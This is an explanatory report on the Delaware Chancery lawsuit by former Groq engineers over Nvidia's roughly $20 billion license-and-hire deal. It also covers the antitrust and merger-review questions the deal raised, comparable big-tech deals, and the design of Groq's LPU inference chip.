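# The lawsuit by former Groq engineers over the $20 billion Nvidia deal

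## The Groq–Nvidia deal and the lawsuit in outline

*Serebrin v. Ross* is a lawsuit in the Delaware Court of Chancery over a deal that Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, made in December 2025 with Groq, a smaller chip company. For about $20 billion, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired most of its engineers. It bought no Groq shares, and Groq remained a separate company. Benjamin Serebrin and Joshua Rubin, two former Groq engineers who had owned its stock, sued on October 2, 2026. They contend that Groq's directors in effect sold the company without a stockholder vote and without looking for a better price, and that insiders took value owed to all stockholders. Groq rejects the accusations.

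In a license-and-hire deal, a buyer licenses a company's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. The press often calls this a "reverse acqui-hire", after "acqui-hire", an older word for buying a small company mainly to get its employees.

### Groq before the deal

Jonathan Ross founded Groq in 2016 after working at Google on the TPU, the company's in-house AI chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*. Groq's main product was the language processing unit, or LPU, a chip for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. A company trains a model once but runs it for every request, so demand for inference chips grows with use.

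DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia seals tech licensing deal with AI startup Groq, hires key execs* explained at the time that Nvidia dominated chips for training but faced competition in inference from its older rival Advanced Micro Devices and startups such as Groq and Cerebras Systems. Groq was therefore competing with Nvidia before its engineers moved there.

In September 2025 Groq raised $750 million from investors at a valuation of $6.9 billion. A private company's valuation is roughly the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares. A buyer of the whole company might have paid more or less, but because Groq was not listed on a stock exchange, this valuation is the closest thing to a market value from before the deal.

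### The announcement and the two sums

Groq announced the arrangement on its website on December 24, 2025. It described a "non-exclusive" license of its inference technology, meaning the owner can still use the technology and license it to others. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported that day that Nvidia would build Groq's chip design into its future products and that Groq would continue as an independent company with a new chief executive.

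Early reports of the deal conflicted. Just after CNBC reported that Nvidia was buying Groq outright for $20 billion, a source close to the matter told AFP, in a story SpaceDaily carried, that no sale had taken place. Ten months later, the plaintiffs argued for something close to CNBC's first version, while Groq still calls the deal a licensing agreement.

Groq published no financial terms. A person involved in the deal told Ma, Kruppa and colleagues, reporters at The Information, that it was worth about $20 billion, which they noted was about three times Groq's September valuation. They could not tell whether the figure included later payments tied to the performance of the people Nvidia had hired. Four days after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) confirmed the figure and added that Groq's shareholders would receive large payouts even though no ownership stake in Groq was changing hands.

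The $20 billion consists of a $17 billion license fee that Nvidia agreed to pay Groq and $3 billion in Nvidia stock for the Groq employees who moved. The stock was in restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of company shares that an employee receives over time while staying in the job. Much of the dispute is about the difference between these two payments. A license fee goes to the company, whose stockholders share in the money if the company distributes it, while an RSU goes only to the individual employee.

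Ross and Groq's president, Sunny Madra, left for Nvidia along with other members of the engineering team. Paul Hastings (2025), the law firm that advised Groq on the license, confirmed on December 31 that they had already joined. Simon Edwards became Groq's chief executive.

### Who owns a startup

The lawsuit is about stockholders' rights, which differ among holders in a company like Groq. Venture capital funds and other outside investors normally buy preferred stock. If the company is sold or closes down, they collect a fixed sum, usually what they paid, before anyone else gets money. Founders and employees normally hold common stock, which shares in whatever remains. Preferred stockholders can usually convert their shares into common stock if that would pay more, and it probably would here because the deal price was nearly three times Groq's last valuation. The order of payment, which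 causes many disputes when a startup sells at a loss, is therefore unlikely to be the main issue. The plaintiffs object to other advantages that they say the funds and the executives received.

Employees also hold options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed when the company grants them. If the fixed price is $2 and the share is later worth $10, the option is worth $8. Employees earn their options over several years, a process called vesting, and normally lose the unvested part if they leave early. A company can speed up vesting, and Serebrin and Rubin allege that Groq did so for insiders and cancelled the unvested options of rank-and-file employees.

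### The court and the parties

The Court of Chancery is Delaware's court for disputes about how companies are run. Its judges, a chancellor and several vice chancellors, decide cases without a jury. The court has a national role because so many American companies incorporate in Delaware. It received over 1,500 new cases in 2025, according to the Delaware law firm Potter Anderson's *2025 Year in Review*.

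The Groq case, C.A. No. 2026-1291-LWW, is before Vice Chancellor Lori Will, whom the last three letters identify. Will also handled *Shafi v. Chien*, a partly similar case over the social media startup Get Together Inc. According to Reynolds (2025), in *Chancery Lets Suit Over Who Caused Get Together Inc.'s Break-Up Continue*, founders and other common stockholders accused three venture capital firms, and the directors who represented them, of pulling out and emptying the company's $40 million cash reserve. Will let most of the claims go forward in March 2025. The comparison is limited because Get Together collapsed, while Groq's stockholders received billions of dollars.

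Serebrin and Rubin both left Groq before the Nvidia deal and kept their shares, according to 金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026), a Chinese news report based on CNBC and the Financial Times. They were therefore not among the employees to whom Nvidia offered stock, and anything they received from the deal they received as stockholders. According to the report, they still hold Groq shares, but Rutz (2026) calls them former stockholders in *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. Rutz's description fits better with one of the remedies they seek, the difference between what they received for their shares and what the shares were fairly worth. The Israeli business newspaper Globes names Anat Alon-Beck, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University who has written on stockholder rights and corporate governance, as one of their lawyers.

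It is less clear whom they are suing. A summary by the law firm Mogin Law in the National Law Review lists Groq's "directors, officers, and successor entity". The successor is Groq LLC, which now runs a cloud computing business. Groq, Inc. converted into this limited liability company in 2026. Rutz mentions the directors and only one former officer, and Tom's Hardware mentions the former board and Ross. The short title of the case confirms that Ross is a defendant but leaves open whether Madra is one too.

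None of these accounts lists Nvidia as a defendant. A buyer bargains for itself and owes no special loyalty to the other company's stockholders. To hold Nvidia liable, the plaintiffs would normally have to show that it knowingly helped Groq's directors breach their own duties. The accounts also don't list as defendants the four investment funds that the plaintiffs tie to Groq's board: BlackRock, Social Capital, Infinitum and Disruptive. Tom's Hardware reports that the plaintiffs call them "conflicted funds" but have not sued them. The plaintiffs in the Get Together case did sue investment firms, which the caption of the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Shafi v. Chien* lists alongside the individual directors.

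### The duties and the two kinds of claim

Directors and officers of a Delaware corporation owe the company and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. They must inform themselves properly before making decisions and put the interests of the company and its stockholders ahead of their own. A director who negotiates a sale while arranging a job with the buyer has a clear conflict of interest, but the conflict alone does not breach the duty. Whether there was a breach depends largely on what the other directors knew about the conflict and what they did about it.

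Serebrin and Rubin bring both class and derivative claims. In a class claim, a few stockholders sue on behalf of a group that suffered the same direct harm, and any money recovered goes to the group's members. The class here is only proposed until the court approves it. In a derivative claim, a stockholder sues on behalf of the company for harm done to it, typically because the directors who would have to bring the suit are the people accused. Any money recovered goes to the company.

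Derivative claims are awkward for the plaintiffs because any damages would go to Groq LLC and so benefit its current owners, including the funds that the plaintiffs accuse of having profited by staying in. Delaware courts also generally require a derivative plaintiff to own stock from the time of the alleged wrong until the case ends, with narrow exceptions. In 2026 Groq paid its minority stockholders for their shares and ended their ownership (the cash-out). If Serebrin and Rubin were among them, the defendants can argue that the two can no longer bring the derivative claims, whatever the merits. The class claims, especially those over the cash-out price, do not have that weakness.

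### What the plaintiffs claim and how Groq answered

The complaint became public on October 5, 2026. The description below is based on summaries by Mogin Law and news organizations, not the filing itself, so it may oversimplify the legal arguments or omit their qualifications.

The plaintiffs claim that the license and the hiring together disposed of substantially all of Groq's assets, which requires an advance stockholder vote under Section 271 of Delaware's corporation statute. They claim that the directors had a duty to seek the best value reasonably available and made no serious attempt to find other buyers before signing. They accuse Ross and Madra of negotiating with Nvidia while discussing their own jobs and pay there, and the board of granting special benefits to the affiliated funds. They argue that at least part of the $3 billion in Nvidia stock was payment for Groq's engineering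 organization, so all stockholders should have shared in it. They also say that Groq paid minority stockholders too little in the cash-out. Besides money, they want a ruling that the defendants must prove the transaction entirely fair, in both its process and its price.

Most accounts say there was no stockholder vote, but Globes reports the allegation that stockholders voted only some months after the signing. Both can be right if the complaint is about the lack of the prior vote that the statute requires.

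Groq told CNBC that the suit is "meritless" and that the license "delivered exceptional value for Groq, our investors, and our employees". It intends to defend itself, according to Boursorama's *L'accord de 20 milliards de dollars entre Nvidia et Groq*, a French summary of the Financial Times report. These press statements do not address the individual claims. The point about value has some force, because the license fee alone was about two and a half times investors' valuation of the whole company three months earlier. The Bloomberg Opinion columnist Matt Levine, whose view Mogin Law discusses, also doubts that the deal shortchanged outside stockholders, because key employees often get extra pay in ordinary acquisitions too.

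A high price is not a complete defense, however, because it does not defeat the claim that stockholders had a right to vote. The plaintiffs also argue that the price left out the technology's future growth and its value to Nvidia. Comparing the price with the September valuation cannot test that argument, because investors in September were valuing Groq as an independent company.

### Chronology and state of the case

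While the private dispute was taking shape, the deal also drew attention in Washington as a possible way around merger review. In February, Elizabeth Warren and other senators urged the antitrust agencies to investigate it (Senator Warren's office, 2026). In March, Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia about the shrinking competition in the chip market (*Letter from Senators Warren, Blumenthal to Nvidia on Groq Deal*). The most recent published item on the lawsuit is Dubin's (2026) legal commentary of November 4, *How Groq-Nvidia Suit Tests Venture Capital Exit Math*.

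| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Groq raises $750 million at a $6.9 billion valuation | Tom's Hardware |
| December 24, 2025 | Groq announces the Nvidia license and the departure of executives | Bloomberg Law |
| December 24, 2025 | The deal closes, according to the complaint | National Law Review |
| December 31, 2025 | Groq's law firm confirms that Ross and Madra have joined Nvidia | Paul Hastings |
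| January 2026 | The chair of the Federal Trade Commission says the agency is beginning to examine deals of this type | Tom's Hardware |
| February 2026 | Senators urge the antitrust agencies to investigate | Senator Warren's office |
| March 19, 2026 | Two senators write to Nvidia about the deal | Warren and Blumenthal |
| 2026, before August | Groq distributes license proceeds, becomes Groq LLC and cashes out minority stockholders | National Law Review |
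| June 2026 | Groq raises $650 million | Tom's Hardware |
| August 2026 | Groq LLC raises $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | The New York Times reports a Justice Department request to Nvidia for information | Tom's Hardware |
| October 2, 2026 | Serebrin and Rubin file their complaint | National Law Review |
| October 5, 2026 | The complaint becomes public | Tom's Hardware |
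| November 4, 2026 | A legal commentary on the case appears, with no new court step reported | Dubin |

As of early December 2026, no news outlet had reported an answer from the defendants, a motion to dismiss, a case schedule or a second lawsuit over the same deal. The court's docket may contain routine filings that went unreported.

Defendants in a case like this usually begin with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The judge does not yet decide whether Ross bargained for a job at the wrong moment, or what Groq's shares were worth. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, and outsiders may learn far more about how the board reached its decision. Reaching that stage could take a while. The Get Together case has a 2023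 docket number, and Will ruled on dismissal in March 2025.

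## Why large technology companies license and hire instead of buying

Microsoft set the pattern for license-and-hire deals in March 2024, and Amazon, Google and Meta made similar deals over the next sixteen months. Critics say the purpose is to avoid merger review. That is probably a large part of it, but buyers can also move faster and leave behind the parts of a business they do not want. Lawyers disagree about whether these deals avoid review at all.

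### The steps of a license-and-hire deal

Microsoft made a deal with Inflection AI, a chatbot startup that investors had valued at about $4 billion. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) reconstructs the deal from news reports. Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for a non-exclusive license to its technology and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring of its staff. The promise was useful because a company that loses its whole team to a rival may have claims over confidential information or broken employment terms. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and nearly all of Inflection's roughly 70 employees, who negotiated their new pay with Microsoft. Inflection used the $650 million to pay off its investors, appointed new managers and began selling its technology to businesses.

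Companies have some choice in how they label these payments. Fridman points out that Microsoft could have assigned more of the money to the promise not to sue and less to the license, and that the investors would hardly have minded. Investors would mind if the buyer moved money from the license fee into employees' pay, as Serebrin and Rubin say happened with at least part of the $3 billion in Nvidia stock.

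A large fee for a non-exclusive license looks odd when the startup is losing the people who would have kept improving the technology. In *No Exit*, Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025) regard such fees mainly as a way to pay off the venture capital investors. That view seems too strong for the Groq deal, because Nvidia needed permission to build a processor with Groq's chip technology, no matter which engineers it hired. Nvidia announced such a processor, designed for inference, in March 2026, according to a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published.

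### What a merger would have required

In an ordinary merger, the buyer acquires the whole company, and the merger agreement sets what each class of shares receives. Three safeguards normally apply to a deal of this size: the companies notify the antitrust agencies and wait before closing, the target's stockholders vote, and stockholders who do not support the merger can often seek appraisal, in which the Court of Chancery determines the fair value of their shares and the company pays it.

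A license-and-hire deal splits the transaction into parts that normally don't require a stockholder vote or trigger appraisal rights. A board can usually approve a license without stockholders, as it would any other commercial contract, though the Groq plaintiffs say this license was so extensive that Delaware law required a vote. Employees sign their own contracts with the buyer, and the startup's stockholders don't vote on those either. The board then decides when and how to pay out the license fee. Because no merger has taken place, stockholders who dislike the price of the license have no appraisal right at that point.

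The fifth piece, the company that continues in name, matters most to the employees who stay. In a merger, the parties must decide what happens to every share and option. A license doesn't require this, so remaining employees may keep equity in a business that has lost its founders and much of its technical staff. Fridman writes that such equity often ends up worthless. Groq's stockholders did far better, but the plaintiffs' complaint about cancelled options concerns the same weakness in license deals.

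Skipping the safeguards can also benefit stockholders. A merger may take months to close, and a regulator may stop it. According to the complaint, the Groq deal closed the day it was announced, which no reportable merger could have done.

### How the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act works

Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act) in 1976 because the antitrust agencies had found it very hard to separate companies that had already merged. The act lets the agencies review a merger before it closes. The buyer and the target each file a form with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which share responsibility for merger review. The filing describes the deal and the two businesses, and includes internal documents in which executives assessed the deal's effect on competition.

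The companies then wait, normally for 30 days, and may close the deal if neither agency acts in that time. An agency with doubts can demand much more material through a "second request", which extends the wait, and it can ask a court to block the deal.

According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide, deals worth more than $133.9 million may need a filing, depending on the size of the companies. Above $535.5 million, their size no longer matters. These thresholds took effect in February 2026, shortly after the Groq deal, but a $17 billion payment would have far exceeded any recent threshold. The dispute is about whether Nvidia acquired anything that the act covers.

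Chambers puts the maximum penalty for failing to file, or for closing too early, at $54,540 a day. If Nvidia owed a filing and the penalty ran from December 24, 2025 to December 5, 2026, the maximum would be about $19 million, roughly 0.1% of the license fee. Agencies usually settle for less, and even the maximum would not deter a company as rich as Nvidia.

Delay and the risk of a lawsuit are much more serious obstacles to a purchase. The FTC sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia gave up the purchase two months later. Buying Groq would have meant buying another chip company, this time a direct competitor.

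### Why the structure may fall outside the act

The HSR Act covers purchases of voting shares, assets and controlling interests in unincorporated businesses. The FTC office that administers the filing system has long held that a non-exclusive license does not count as an asset under the Act, whatever its price. Hiring people does not require a filing either, even if they are the most important people in the company. The law firm article *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (HSF Kramer, 2026) relies on both points to defend the structure of the Groq deal.

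It is reasonable to treat exclusive and non-exclusive licenses differently. An exclusive license is close to a sale because the owner gives up the right to use the technology or license it to anyone else, while a non-exclusive license leaves the owner with both rights. Under the agencies' 2017 guidance, which Fridman discusses, they can still apply merger analysis to a nominally non-exclusive license that is exclusive in practice. HSF Kramer accepts that this could happen, for example if the startup dissolves after granting the license. Groq did not dissolve, and it remains free to license its technology to others. The senators reply that few companies will want a license now that the engineers who would have improved the technology work for Nvidia.

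The FTC also has a rule, Rule 801.90, that requires the agencies to disregard any device whose purpose is to avoid a filing and to apply the act to the substance of the transaction. They have enforced it only occasionally. In the late 1980s they pursued investors who had banks buy shares for them so that their own holdings stayed below the threshold. In 2016 Canon paid $6.1 billion for options and one non-voting share in Toshiba's medical business, while a specially created company held the voting shares until the agencies had cleared the deal. Canon and Toshiba later paid $2.5 million each to settle.

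HSF Kramer argues that Nvidia's deal has none of the features of those cases. Nobody held Groq's shares on Nvidia's behalf, and Nvidia had no option to take over the company later. The firm would apply the rule to a transaction with real economic effects only if there were some sign of subterfuge.

After the Canon settlement, FTC staff proposed a stricter test based on whether the benefit that motivated a deal's structure came from avoiding or delaying a filing. If Nvidia chose a license mainly because it could close at once, the structure might well fail that test. But that motive alone would not create a duty to file, because the agencies would still have to show that the transaction was, in substance, an acquisition of shares or assets.

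### The argument that Nvidia acquired assets

Fridman argues that a startup's most valuable assets are its business information and know-how, and that both move to the buyer with the staff and the license. The best evidence comes from divestiture orders, in which companies agree to sell part of a business so that a merger can proceed. These orders have listed know-how and technical information among the assets to sell. One, in a 2019 case involving US Foods, defined business information to include employees' unwritten knowledge. Fridman reasons that if a company can sell such knowledge under an order, another can acquire it in a license-and-hire deal.

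Fridman partly acknowledges a weakness in the argument: no divestiture order has treated employees themselves as assets. Know-how in those orders usually moved together with factories, brands or other parts of a business. Engineers can resign from Nvidia at any time, and Nvidia cannot sell them. Treating every large recruitment as an acquisition would also burden the ordinary competition for staff that tends to raise their pay.

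Licensing a company's technology and hiring its staff together look much more like buying a working business than either does alone. A newly hired engineer brings general skill but normally has no right to use a former employer's secret designs without a license. Nvidia obtained Groq's designs, permission to use them and many of the people who understood them in one transaction.

David Wong makes a related argument in the Yale Law Journal that human capital is an asset under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main federal law against harmful mergers. The National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* summarizes his argument. A court could accept it without deciding that Nvidia should have filed notice under the HSR Act, because the agencies can challenge an acquisition under Section 7 even if no notice was required.

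On March 19, 2026, a senior FTC antitrust official said that license-and-hire deals clearly amount to acquisitions of assets (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). The official also warned that companies that fail to file may violate both the HSR Act and the Clayton Act (Kowarski, 2026).

Six days later, however, the two agencies asked the public whether the existing rules adequately capture these deals, and said they were considering changes to cover some non-exclusive licenses and license-and-hire deals (FTC, *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification*, 2026). Nvidia can cite that as a sign that the rules did not clearly cover its deal in December 2025. The agencies can answer that they were only clarifying what the act already required. Nvidia seems to have the better argument on the narrow question of whether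 it had to file, mainly because the FTC's own office had told companies for years that such licenses needed no notice.

Some deals would need a filing if the agencies treated them as asset purchases. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (January 2026) advised companies that decide not to report such a deal to consider documenting the decision.

### How Groq compares with other deals

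The table covers the best-known deals and two other Nvidia deals. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* describes the larger of those two, a deal with the AI model developer Poolside. A dash marks payment terms missing from the sources named in the last column.

| Deal | Date | Sum | What moved | Payment to investors and remaining staff | Source |
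|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Non-exclusive license; nearly all of about 70 staff | Inflection used the money to pay off investors; few staff remained | Fridman |
| Amazon–Adept | June 2024 | Undisclosed | License; founders and nearly two-thirds of staff | Investors recovered their money without a profit; staff terms — | Fridman |
| Google–Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | License; founders and 30 employees | — | Fridman |
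| Amazon–Covariant | August 2024 | $380 million | Non-exclusive license; founders and about a quarter of staff | — | Fridman |
| Meta–Scale AI | June 2025 | About $14 billion | 49% stake; chief executive and some senior technical staff | Accel, an early investor, expected $2.5 billion; staff terms — | Fridman |
| Google–Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive license; chief executive and several key staff | — | Fridman; The National Law Review |
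| Nvidia–Enfabrica | September 2025 | Over $900 million | License; chief executive | — | Senator Elizabeth Warren's office |
| Nvidia–Poolside | By September 2026 | $6 billion | License to its "model factory"; 109 staff | — | The Next Web |

Meta's deal with Scale AI differs from the others because Meta bought equity and, by Fridman's account, took no license. The HSR Act can apply to a minority stake, but only if the shares carry voting rights. Scale's stockholders also kept just over half of a company in which Meta now had a large investment. Groq's stockholders had no such arrangement with Nvidia at the time of the license.

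Investors' results varied widely. Microsoft's payment was about one-sixth of Inflection's last valuation. Google paid Character.AI 2.7 times its valuation of about $1 billion, close to the multiple Nvidia paid for Groq's license. These ratios give little information about how the money reached different equity holders.

Employees who stay behind depend heavily on what happens to the company next. Google did not hire most of Windsurf's staff, but within days the AI coding startup Cognition bought the remaining business and announced that every employee would share financially in that sale. Google's deal had not guaranteed that outcome.

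Broughman and colleagues argue that several of these startups were valuable enough to justify a normal acquisition, and they take this as evidence of an attempt to evade merger review. The inference is reasonable, but it does not exclude other motives. Google wanted particular people from Windsurf, and a license let it hire them without taking on the rest of the staff and the company's obligations. The same could be true of Nvidia, which did not take Groq's cloud business.

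It is unclear whether stockholders sued over any of the comparison deals. Fridman suggests that one reason founders want investors paid is to avoid lawsuits. A generous payout may give stockholders less reason to sue, and a private settlement might leave little public record, so the lack of a well-known case would be weak evidence that everyone considered these deals fair.

### The response in Washington

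The official response to the Groq deal began within weeks, when FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said on January 15, 2026, that the agency could examine talent deals even when companies had not filed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). He was also worried about companies that hire scarce experts mainly to keep them away from rivals.

The next day the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said on Bloomberg Television that the agency was starting to examine whether such deals were meant to avoid merger review. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups* reported that he blamed aggressive antitrust enforcement under President Biden for driving companies to the workaround. That explanation is plausible for the early deals, but it does not fully explain why the practice grew after the administration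 changed in January 2025. Ferguson also said the FTC would consider whether it needed to issue guidance, according to Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector*. In March the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, Omeed Assefi, called these deals a "red flag".

Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal wrote to both agencies on February 4 about the Groq deal and five others, which they called "de facto mergers". In their March 19 letter to Nvidia, Warren and Blumenthal asked why it had not bought Groq outright, what share of Groq's workforce it had hired or would hire, and who would own the LPU technology. They wanted answers by April 3.

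Their argument about competition concerned the chip market as well as the form of the deal. They wrote that Nvidia controlled roughly 90% of the market for high-end data center graphics processors, while Groq advertised chips up to ten times as energy-efficient for running large language models. They also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips for some inference work, but the talks ended after the Nvidia deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. If the report is accurate, at least one very large customer lost a possible alternative to Nvidia. The report does not show that Groq could have supplied OpenAI at that scale, or that OpenAI had no other options.

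The New York Times reported in September that the Justice Department had opened an inquiry into the deal shortly after the December announcement and had sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. Two people with knowledge of the inquiry told the newspaper that the department might find no wrongdoing, or might fine Nvidia but would probably not require it to undo the deal. The full account is in The Indian Express article *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*.

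Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed" and said the law encourages startups and protects the right of inventors and workers to pursue their dreams. The Next Web observed that this defends the result but doesn't address whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid scrutiny. The more direct defense is that the license is non-exclusive, Groq still operates, and its engineers were free to change employers.

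Groq's later fundraising supports that defense somewhat, because it shows that investors still thought the business was worth financing. But Nvidia planned to take part in the $350 million round Groq announced in August, according to The Indian Express, and a company that takes money from Nvidia may be a less independent competitor.

Reporting since September suggests that the department's interest in Nvidia extends beyond the missing filing. In late October, Reuters reported that officials had looked into whether Nvidia offered customers larger allocations of its AI chips if they also bought networking equipment and Groq processors. The story, which NDTV published as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, relied on two anonymous sources. Such offers could raise antitrust concerns even if the original license was lawful, because Nvidia might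 be using its dominant product to win a newer market.

On November 12 Semafor reported a Justice Department antitrust investigation of Nvidia but did not say what it covered, so it is unclear whether this is the Groq inquiry, the wider one or something else. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens* says that Huang, to whom the senators had addressed their March letter, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive hours before Semafor's report. Neither report describes an enforcement action over Groq.

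### Harm to competition and harm to stockholders

Antitrust law protects competition, and through it the customers who buy chips and computing services. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition, so courts consider a deal's likely future effects. In a September 2026 article on license-and-hire deals, the National Association of Attorneys General explains that courts assess probabilities because nobody can observe how a startup would have developed on its own. Groq's small share of the chip market in 2025 would therefore not be enough to show that the deal was lawful. Its plans, its technical prospects and Nvidia's private view of it as a rival could matter more.

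Such a case would still be difficult. In Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, a former FTC official described Section 7 as challenging to apply to these deals. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and Antitrust* calls the concern about them misplaced. Nvidia could also argue that it will bring Groq's technology to far more customers than Groq could have reached. If it does, the deal might improve the products available even though it weakened a competitor.

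Fiduciary law governs how Groq's directors treated the company and its stockholders. The same fact can count against a deal under antitrust law and in its favor under fiduciary law. If Nvidia paid an unusually high price to remove a rival and protect its profits, customers could suffer while Groq's stockholders benefited from the premium. A deal that left competition unharmed could still be unfair to stockholders if the directors neglected better offers or let insiders take too much.

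An antitrust ruling would not settle the Delaware claims either. Section 7 applies when a company acquires any part of another's assets, while Delaware law requires a shareholder vote only when a company disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. Any fine would go to the Treasury, and closing the inquiry would not clear the directors of disloyalty.

The reason for choosing a license matters in both disputes. Groq's directors could argue that a merger with Nvidia would have faced a long review and might never have closed, so stockholders were better off getting money at once. A court might find that persuasive. But if the directors' records showed that the parties chose a license to avoid a filing, the same records could support the government's case under Rule 801.90. The directors' argument also leaves open how they should have divided the proceeds.

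## What Nvidia received: the chip design and the engineers

Most of Serebrin and Rubin's legal claims depend on the factual claim that Nvidia obtained Groq's working chip business. For that, Nvidia would need a design ready for production, permission to use it, and people who could fix its faults and design the next version, and it appears to have obtained all three. It did not obtain Groq's patents, customers or cloud service, and the two sides are likely to disagree about what those were worth once the engineers had left.

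### How an LPU works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Nvidia's main product, the graphics processing unit (GPU), keeps the weights in separate memory chips beside the processor. When a GPU serves a single user, fetching the weights usually takes longer than the calculation, so much of the processor sits idle.

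Groq kept the weights on the processor itself, in SRAM, a very fast type of memory that takes up a lot of room on a chip. GPUs also have some SRAM, but they use it as a cache, a temporary store for data the processor is about to need. Groq described its SRAM as "primary weight storage (not cache)", according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal*.

An ordinary processor has circuits that determine, while a program is running, what happens next and where the data comes from. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, Groq removed these circuits and moved their job to the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip. The compiler plans what every part of the chip will do in every clock cycle before the model starts to run.

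### Why one model needs many chips

SRAM is fast, but a chip has room for very little of it. The LP30, the first chip to come out of the deal, has 500 megabytes of SRAM and reads it at 150 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia. Nvidia's new Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of slower memory, which it reads at 22 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera Rubin Platform* (2026).

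Suppose a model has 31 billion weights and each takes up one byte, so that the whole model takes up 31 gigabytes.

| | LP30 | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 500 megabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Reading speed per chip | 150 terabytes per second | 22 terabytes per second |
| Chips needed to hold the weights | 62 | 1 |
| Shortest time for those chips to read all the weights once | 3.3 microseconds | About 1,400 microseconds |

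The last row overstates the LP30's advantage because it compares 62 LP30s with one Rubin GPU. If 62 Rubin GPUs divided up the same model, they could read it in about 23 microseconds, and the LP30's lead would shrink from more than 400 times to about seven times.

But dividing a model among so many GPUs also causes delays. The chips have to combine their partial results many times for every token, and Nvidia explains in a technical article that the fixed time needed to coordinate them can cancel out the time saved. Before each transfer, the system has to choose a link, synchronize the two ends and settle any conflict with other transfers.

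The compiler for Groq's LPUs plans every transfer in advance, so a chip can send its results in 320-byte pieces as soon as they are ready. This makes it practical to spread one user's request over many chips. The compiler is therefore as much a part of Groq's technology as the circuits, and a buyer would probably struggle to adapt it to new models without some of the people who wrote it.

A full rack contains 256 LP30s, with 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total. That is more than enough for the model in the example, although a long conversation also takes up memory. A model with a trillion weights would need about 2,000 chips, or nearly eight racks. Groq's earlier chips had only 230 megabytes each, so the same model would have needed more than 4,300 of them.

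Nvidia therefore sells the rack, which it calls the Groq 3 LPX, for use alongside its GPUs. In the simplest arrangement, the GPUs process the user's prompt and the LPUs generate the answer. Nvidia describes in another article how the two can also divide the work on each token. In that arrangement, the GPUs handle the part that draws on the earlier conversation, and the LPUs do much of the remaining calculation.

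### Why Nvidia wanted the technology

An AI model earns revenue only when people use it, and the cost and speed of its answers then matter a great deal. Fortune's *Nvidia's Groq bet shows that the economics of AI chip building are still unsettled* (2025) gave this as background to the deal.

Speed matters especially for AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps to finish a task and need the model's output before each one. A hundred tokens a second is fast enough for a human reader, but Nvidia vice president Ian Buck set a target of up to 1,500 for agents exchanging messages with each other, according to Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026).

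The LPX has already exceeded that rate on a fairly small model. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, measured 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, with a 100,000-token prompt. The next-fastest public service managed 870. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) points out that the comparison was uneven, because the LPX handled one request at a time on a private system while the other services shared their hardware among customers. Gemma 4 also fits into a single rack. The result is good evidence that the chip is fast, but it doesn't show how economical the LPX would be with a very large model and many users. For that case, Nvidia itself projects up to 35 times more output per megawatt than its previous generation of GPUs.

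Nvidia's product decisions are probably better evidence of how much it valued the technology. It withdrew the Rubin CPX, an inference chip it had designed itself and announced only in September 2025, to concentrate on shipping the LPU. The CPX was for processing long prompts and the LPU is for writing answers, so they were not direct substitutes, but few companies would drop their own product for a licensed one they considered marginal. Amazon's cloud division said in March that it would deploy the new LPUs.

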